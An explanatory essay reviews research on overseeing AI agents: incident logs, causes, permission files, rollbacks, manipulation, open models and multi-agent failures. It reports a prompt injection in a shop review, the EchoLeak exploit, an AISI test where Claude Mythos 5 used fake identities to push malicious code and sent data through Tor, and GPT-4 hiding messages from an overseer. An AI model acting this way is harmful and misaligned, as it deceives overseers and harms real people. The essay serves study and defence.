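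These limits restrict outsiders, but the deployer still holds all the data, and anyone who broke into its systems could get it too. De-identified shopping records can also reveal a person's identity. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data, but they don't develop the idea.

### Finding the cause

A log shows what happened, but investigators still have to work out why. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. They sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

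*System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each seemed beneficial.

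*Contextual factors* are specific to a particular use of the agent. The task may be vague or contain conflicting instructions, a tool may fail or give the agent too much access, and information may be missing, false or malicious. *Cognitive errors* are observable failures in how the agent notices inputs, understands them, chooses what to do or carries it out. Ezell and colleagues use these categories to generate hypotheses, without assuming that agents think as humans do.

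| Type of cause | Possible cause in the kettle case | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The scaffolding failed to filter hidden text out of web pages | System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factor | The review contained an attack, and the agent could spend far more than a kettle costs | User's request, the page as the agent received it, details of the payment tool |
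| Cognitive error | The agent took the review for an instruction from its user, or knew the difference and complied anyway | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

All three causes could be present at once, and a different party could fix each one. The developer could improve the filter, the user could lower the spending limit, and the shop could delete the review.

Much of this information is private, so Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

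| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System | Exact version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and evaluation details, change logs and, in severe cases, secure access for re-running the incident |
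| Tools | What each tool is, what it lets the agent do, what user data it collects | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and after (such as the contents of a shopping cart) |

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation requires. They base this on Anthropic's 2025 policy, which was to keep data for 30 days by default and up to two years for violations of its rules. They would allow longer storage from the start for agents that can buy things through a user's accounts, which would cover the kettle case. Some business customers have agreements under which the deployer stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues would restrict who qualifies for these agreements.

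They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. The public record showed that the safeguards had failed, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for its user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Without the logs, outsiders also could not judge how well the fix dealt with the cause.

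### The UK test of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had far better records when one of its tests went wrong. It was measuring how well several models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The models had internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

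The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI then reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI also found that one agent had left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. An investigator with only one agent's log could easily have missed that connection.

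The records also helped identify causes of the misbehavior. In some runs, faulty instructions, a contextual factor in Ezell and colleagues' terms, led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

The records helped much less in establishing whether the agent knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This is a problem for Ezell and colleagues, who consider written reasoning especially useful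 for finding cognitive errors, although they warn that it may not reflect how a model reaches its decisions. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat the bad behaviour as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and is building monitoring that can block actions during a test. AISI ran the agents itself and had the transcripts of every run, whereas a bank investigating the gift card would start with much less information.

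### Reporting incidents

A deployer may never see the damage its agent does elsewhere, so Chan and colleagues want incident reporting systems that accept reports from agents as well as people. A second shopping agent might recognise the hidden text and report it before the first user saw the charge. Such reports are also one of the few ways to learn about agents that people run on their own computers.

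Agents could also flood the reporting system with convincing but false reports, and an attacker might do this to distract a regulator. Requiring a verified identity would help, but it would reduce anonymity. Reporting an incident can also damage a company's reputation. Aviation deals with this through confidential reporting, but Chan and colleagues expect that holding companies accountable will also require some government intervention.

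Public databases are no substitute because, as Ezell and colleagues found, they depend on news articles and voluntary submissions and lack the logs and system details needed to identify causes. A lesser problem is that the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page, which lists the UK test and its 19 actions, dates their start to 26 July, a day later than AISI does.

### Separate channels and posted rules

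When the shop learns about the review, it may want to stop selling to agents until it has cleaned up its site. An *agent channel* would let the shop block agents without turning people away, because it separates agents' traffic from everyone else's. The channel could be a software interface made for agents or a dedicated block of internet addresses. Chan and colleagues compare it to the guest network on a Wi-Fi router, which restricts what unfamiliar devices can do. A simple interface also gives an attacker fewer places to hide text than a web page does, although injection remains possible.

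Closing the channel achieves little if most agents use the ordinary website, as OpenAI's dots already can. But a shop can also tell agents what they may do on its ordinary pages. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a small file called `agent-permissions.json`. They model it on `robots.txt`, the file that websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to visit. The new file has two main kinds of rule:

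- **Resource rules** cover particular parts of a page. A site could let agents press its "Post" button ten times an hour, or require a person's confirmation before an agent follows a link.
- **Action guidelines** are written in ordinary language and cover behaviour that no single button captures, such as a ban on sending direct messages to other users.

The file can also direct agents to a software interface if the site has one.

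The agent's browser software can enforce a resource rule by checking the file before each click. If the kettle shop had banned agents from pressing the gift card's "Buy" button, the browser would have blocked the purchase even though the hidden text had fooled the model. Action guidelines are weaker because the model has to interpret them and may not comply. A malicious site could also put a prompt injection in its guidelines, so Marro and colleagues want agents to treat the file as untrusted text.

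Nothing forces an agent to read the file. Major search engines generally obey `robots.txt`, but companies that collect data in bulk often ignore it. Marro and colleagues expect the file to suit shops and booking sites better than sites that rely on advertising, which lose money when an agent visits in a person's place. They built a library that applies the rules and a tool that writes the files, which shows that the idea is feasible. They did not measure how often agents comply or how much harm the rules prevent.

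### Reversing the damage

*Rollbacks* are ways to void or undo what an agent has done, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. They could also make people more willing to use agents. For example, two users might let their agents trade on condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

The kettle can go back to the shop, but if the stranger has spent the gift card, somebody has to bear the loss, and the rollback amounts to compensation. Physical injury is an even clearer case of harm that nobody can undo. After the UK test, AISI worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site involved, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. That repaired the site, but people had still lost the time they spent dealing with the agent.

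Easy refunds also create moral hazard, where people take less care because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Users might stop checking their agents, and developers might spend less on oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance by making users pay a premium or part of each loss. It would make sense for developers to pay a share too, since users can do little about a badly designed filter. Shops may resist rollbacks because unpredictable cancellations make it harder to forecast demand.

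### Who should build it

An oversight layer protects its user even if nobody else has one, and rollbacks are similar. Other measures become more useful as more people adopt them. Permission files, for example, are of little use until many shops publish them and many agents read them, so few shops or developers will adopt them first. Marro and colleagues hope to solve this by building the checks into widely used agent software, so that ignoring the rules takes deliberate effort.

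Large companies can solve the problem more easily because they already have networks. Google, for example, introduced its protocol for communication between agents with a number of big businesses. Chan and colleagues warn that smaller competitors may lose even if their designs are better, and that a dominant company might profit from making its system incompatible with others. A poor standard can also be very hard to replace. The protocol that directs traffic between internet networks does not verify the routes that networks announce. Networks have been slow to adopt a secure version, even though in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide.

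Chan and colleagues see a role for governments where private incentives fall short. US law already gives consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges, and a similar rule could cover purchases by hijacked agents. The EU's Digital Markets Act has pushed messaging services to work together, although it is unclear whether similar rules would suit agent infrastructure. Ezell and colleagues want governments to set up secure reporting systems, require companies to keep and share key records, and hire people who can analyse them. Hiring may be the hardest, since they note that regulators may lack the expertise.

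Shops and deployers have commercial reasons to prevent purchases that anger their customers. Public rules are easier to justify for long-term records and refunds, because the company pays for them and much of the benefit goes to other people. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues favour exploring voluntary standards first, to learn which measures justify the loss of privacy before anyone writes them into law. They also suggest that courts could consider compliance when deciding how much a user who runs their own agent should pay for the harm it causes.

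## Manipulation, downloadable models and interactions between agents

A deployer can use its logs to see that a shopping agent read a hidden instruction and bought a gift card. Logs help much less when an agent gradually changes what its user wants, because no single action looks wrong. An agent that someone runs on their own computer may have no deployer to keep a log. Some harms appear only when many agents interact, even though each behaves normally.

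### Manipulation that nobody designed

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), joint lead authors Carroll and Chan and their colleagues asked how an AI system could come to manipulate people against its designers' wishes. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, even between humans, so the paper describes four axes that a definition could use.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if changing their behaviour, beliefs or preferences would increase its reward during training. It has *intent* if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues don't mean that the system has a mind, and they hold its designers responsible either way. *Covertness* is how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change them. *Harm* is the hardest to define. On one definition they discuss,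 an action harms someone who would have been better off overall without it.

A video site's recommender shows how an incentive can arise by accident. At each step *t*, the user is in some state *s*<sub>t</sub>, which includes their interests and mood. The system picks a video and receives a reward *r*<sub>t</sub>, such as the minutes watched. If it learns to maximise only the next reward, it picks a video that suits the user's current state. If it learns to maximise the total, *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>T</sub>, it also takes into account how today's video changes the user's later states, which affect later rewards. Suppose that angry people watch for longer. The system can then increase its total reward by making users angrier, although the engineers only asked for viewing time.

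A system with an incentive to manipulate its users may not do so, because it may have too little data or training to find the strategy. Carroll and colleagues see some evidence that real recommenders have found simple forms of manipulation. Platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that the systems were favouring them, though supply and demand could explain part of this. Several platforms seemed to be considering longer-term measures of success, partly to reduce clickbait. That could make subtler manipulation more likely, because a system that plans further ahead has more opportunities to change its users.

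Showing that a recommender has manipulated anyone is difficult. Outside researchers rarely get access, and companies have little reason to help with a study that could embarrass them. Twitter published parts of its algorithm but not the model weights, which matter most for an audit. Researchers also need to know how users would have changed without the system. People's views shift anyway, and it is unclear whether the right comparison is a chronological feed, a rival's recommender or no platform. It is also hard to test whether the influence was covert, because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

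Even with good data, somebody has to decide which changes are harmful. A program that teaches mathematics is supposed to change its students' beliefs, but people will disagree about whether a news feed harms its readers by moving them to the left or right. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. This would base the judgement on users' own wishes. But platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers, and a manipulated user might approve of the result.

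Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies their framework to the Act's rules on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, using intent to separate systematic manipulation from accidents. The paper warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, because covertness is a good proxy that sometimes fails.

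Researchers have since measured part of the problem in conversations. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a finding by Shen and colleagues that agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs in the short term while giving everyday advice. The paper uses the same measure, belief shift, to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can protect users. Belief shift is much easier to measure than harm, and an experimenter who builds the manipulative agent already knows its incentives. These advantages help little with a commercial shopping agent, whose log would show what it recommended but not what the user would otherwise have wanted.

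### Cheaper fine-tuning of downloadable models

A downloadable model is one whose weights anyone can obtain, run and modify. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) can give it new abilities at a small fraction of the cost of building it. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023), Chan, Bucknall and colleagues argued that fine-tuning was becoming cheaper and easier to share, and that this would probably increase hazards. Chan was joint first author. The paper treats risk as the product of hazard (the severity and prevalence of sources of harm), exposure and vulnerability. It examines only hazard, so it doesn't establish that overall risk will rise.

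Fine-tuning already took far fewer resources than it once had. A method called LoRA cut the number of parameters to train in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000, apparently without hurting performance. Combining LoRA with less precise numbers reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold. People can also pool their computers. In one experiment, training over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. Groups may also be able to fine-tune separate models for different skills and merge them.

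Cheaper fine-tuning could lead to more malicious use, because a suitably trained model could coach small groups that want to carry out attacks. It would also help people trying to stop attacks, but Chan and colleagues argue that it would make attacks easier overall. They acknowledge that the models of 2023 did not seem useful for chemical weapons, their main example, and that better defences might reduce the total damage even if attacks became more common.

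Shared fine-tuning makes oversight harder, because many more models would need safety tests. Thorough testing can take experts in several fields a long time, and a loose group of anonymous developers is unlikely to pay for it. Chan and colleagues were less sure that such groups could match the leading companies, and called merging models on that scale highly speculative.

They also describe benefits. Academics need to modify models to study them, and volunteers can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company would support. Civil society groups could build their own fact-checking tools. The proposed mitigations are meant to preserve these uses. A developer might make a model resist fine-tuning for a particular harmful task, remove dangerous knowledge from it, or build safeguards that survive later changes. All three were at an early stage, and ordinary safety training was easy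 to remove.

### Chan's position on open release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a GovAI report by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), went further and concluded that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Chan, then at Mila, is the thirteenth of its 22 authors. The report states that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every claim, so his authorship shows general support at most. The fine-tuning paper is better evidence of his views, and it calls for urgent work on mitigations but not for a ban on open release.

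Defenders of openness, including Jeremy Howard, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Emad Mostaque, point to software, where public code lets many people find and fix flaws. Howard also worries that restricting access would leave the most capable AI to large companies and states. Seger and colleagues agree that open-sourcing has done more good than harm so far, but they doubt that the comparison with software will hold for highly capable models. Flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix than most software bugs. An attacker can remove the safeguards and has no reason to install an improved version. The developer cannot recall a model after release.

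As alternatives, Seger and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages and giving researchers and auditors controlled access. This addresses the argument about research fairly well, but it addresses Howard's argument less well because the developer still decides who gets access. They also propose democratic oversight of AI development, but this would require companies to give up some control, or governments to force them to.

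### Overseeing agents that people run themselves

In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues consider who else could oversee agents when there is no deployer. One candidate is the *compute provider*, the company that supplies the hardware. Running thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power, which is usually cheaper to rent than to own. A cloud company that noticed such an operation could ask its customer for proof of agent identifiers or logs, but it would probably miss one person running a scam with a single agent.

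Service providers could catch smaller operations by refusing agents without IDs, if they can recognise agents that imitate humans. Chan and colleagues suggest using tests that distinguish people from software, or requiring proof of human identity for risky actions, but capable agents may pass the tests and forge the proof.

Both approaches have serious drawbacks. A few companies supply most cloud computing, so monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Hackers could steal the data they collected. ID requirements could push people towards a few large deployers, including ones that log too much or work badly in the user's language. Chan and colleagues would therefore limit the requirements to risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and focus on business use more than personal use. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it leaves most agents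 on home computers unmonitored.

### How far open models lag behind

In 2024 Chan and colleagues expected deployers to handle a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through deployers and deployers are convenient to use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since estimated that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by an average of three months on an index of general capability. Its later estimate on the same index, for models since January 2026, is four months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months on its *Open-weight models* page.

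*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public benchmarks may therefore understate the gap, though even the longest of these estimates is under a year.

So the 2024 premise is still true but offers much less protection than it seemed to. A model a few months behind the leaders can still be capable enough to do damage. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the downloadable models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

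The argument from convenience has held up better. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people who want to use it will have to rent hardware or go through a company that hosts it. Compute providers could therefore plausibly oversee the use of the largest open models, but not of smaller ones that people run at home.

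### Failures between agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation with 44 authors, covers harms that no single agent would cause alone. Chan led the section on governance and helped to organise and edit the report. His name comes second, in a group of organisers who are listed alphabetically. As with the GovAI report, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

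The report divides failures into three kinds according to the agents' goals. In *miscoordination*, agents want the same outcome but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In *conflict*, their goals differ and the result could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. For example, AI assistants might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers' agents keeping prices high.

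A driving experiment illustrates miscoordination. The researchers fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle, which tell drivers to move right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. The two models then had to clear a path together on a simulated road. They failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without the fine-tuning. The models are old, and the researchers deliberately trained them on conflicting rules. Still, testing either model only with others trained on the same country's rules would probably not have revealed the problem.

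Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, since more capable agents may pursue their own interests more effectively. Researchers have also found evidence of collusion in a real market. After German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with some competition. The researchers inferred from the pattern of prices that the algorithms had learned to collude. Someone looking at a single station's records might see only software setting a profitable price.

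The report also names seven risk factors, which can contribute to more than one kind of failure. Most of the examples here are hypothetical, but the textbook is real:

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example from shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A buyer's agent rejects a good used car because it cannot trust the seller's description |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections alters the whole group | One agent's false claim about a shop spreads to thousands of others |
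| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad behaviour | Users prefer agents that bluff in negotiations |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a feedback loop | In 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon raised a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises | The buyer won't pay first and the seller won't ship first |
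| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that its members lack | Harmless agents together find a way around a shop's fraud checks |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new weaknesses | A prompt injection spreads from one agent to those it contacts |

"Emergent agency" means something different here than in the 2023 paper on harms, where it meant that a single system becomes more agentic without anyone intending it.

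Chan's governance section explains why blame is hard to assign. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have expected the harm, the law may hold neither of them liable. When several agents contribute, a court also has to divide responsibility among the people behind them. Existing doctrines could help, but only once the court has decided who is responsible for each agent. Under joint and several liability, for example, a victim can recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties.

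### Communication and commitments

The infrastructure paper by Chan and colleagues offers two partial remedies. *Inter-agent communication* would let agents find and message each other, and perhaps broadcast warnings about a security flaw. In one existing design, agents use ordinary language to agree on a format, then exchange data efficiently in that format. The two drivers could have avoided most of their failures by announcing which way they would turn.

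Messages don't help if neither side believes the other. A *commitment device* is a mechanism that enforces a promise, such as an escrow account that holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Another is an assurance contract, like those on Kickstarter, where people pay only if enough others pledge. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could use similar contracts to fund shared projects or to stop using up a common resource if others stop too. Future agents that develop AI might commit not to exceed certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. Software can enforce some promises automatically, but only if it has reliable information, and it can't easily tell whether a builder has finished a house, for example. A user might also escape a commitment by shutting the agent down, or find that a confused agent has committed money to something the user dislikes.

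The same tools could make collusion easier. Sellers' agents could use a messaging system to agree on a minimum price and a commitment device to punish any seller that undercut it. The sellers would all be better off, but their customers would pay more. Chan and colleagues warn more generally that cooperation between agents can harm people outside the group, including those less able to use the technology. Monitoring the messages would only partly solve the problem. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing.

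### Flooding public services

Agents can also cause problems without communicating. Chan's section of the multi-agent report points out that many institutions work only because people have limited time and ability. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) study what happens when AI removes that limit. They use "agentic flooding" to mean a surge in demand caused by AI making a public service easier to use. They collected 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions and conclude that flooding is probably widespread already, mostly because language models produce text with so little effort. Much of it therefore involves little agency in the sense used in Chan's earlier papers.

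The cases include freedom of information requests, responses to planning consultations and civil court claims, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. A case qualifies if a public body or credible observer attributes the surge to AI, which doesn't prove that AI caused it. British benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022, according to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, but other changes could explain some of the rise. According to the same piece, appealing a council tax band takes one click and costs about 12p.

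More capable agents could add to the pressure on government services. *When AI floods government services*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes agents that would search for benefits their users are entitled to, submit the applications and phone the office with a synthetic voice. Agent IDs and logs would do little to reduce the number of requests, because each one may be lawful and come from a real person with a valid claim. A limit on requests per person would also fail if most people made only one.

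Schmitz and his co-authors expect governments to respond with fees and other barriers instead of building capacity. Barriers would reduce requests, but fees would hurt poor people most, some of whom could not have written a claim without AI. TNO suggests that governments could use AI themselves to answer letters and assess applications. That would keep the services open, but people the system wrongly rejected would still need an official with time to hear their appeal.
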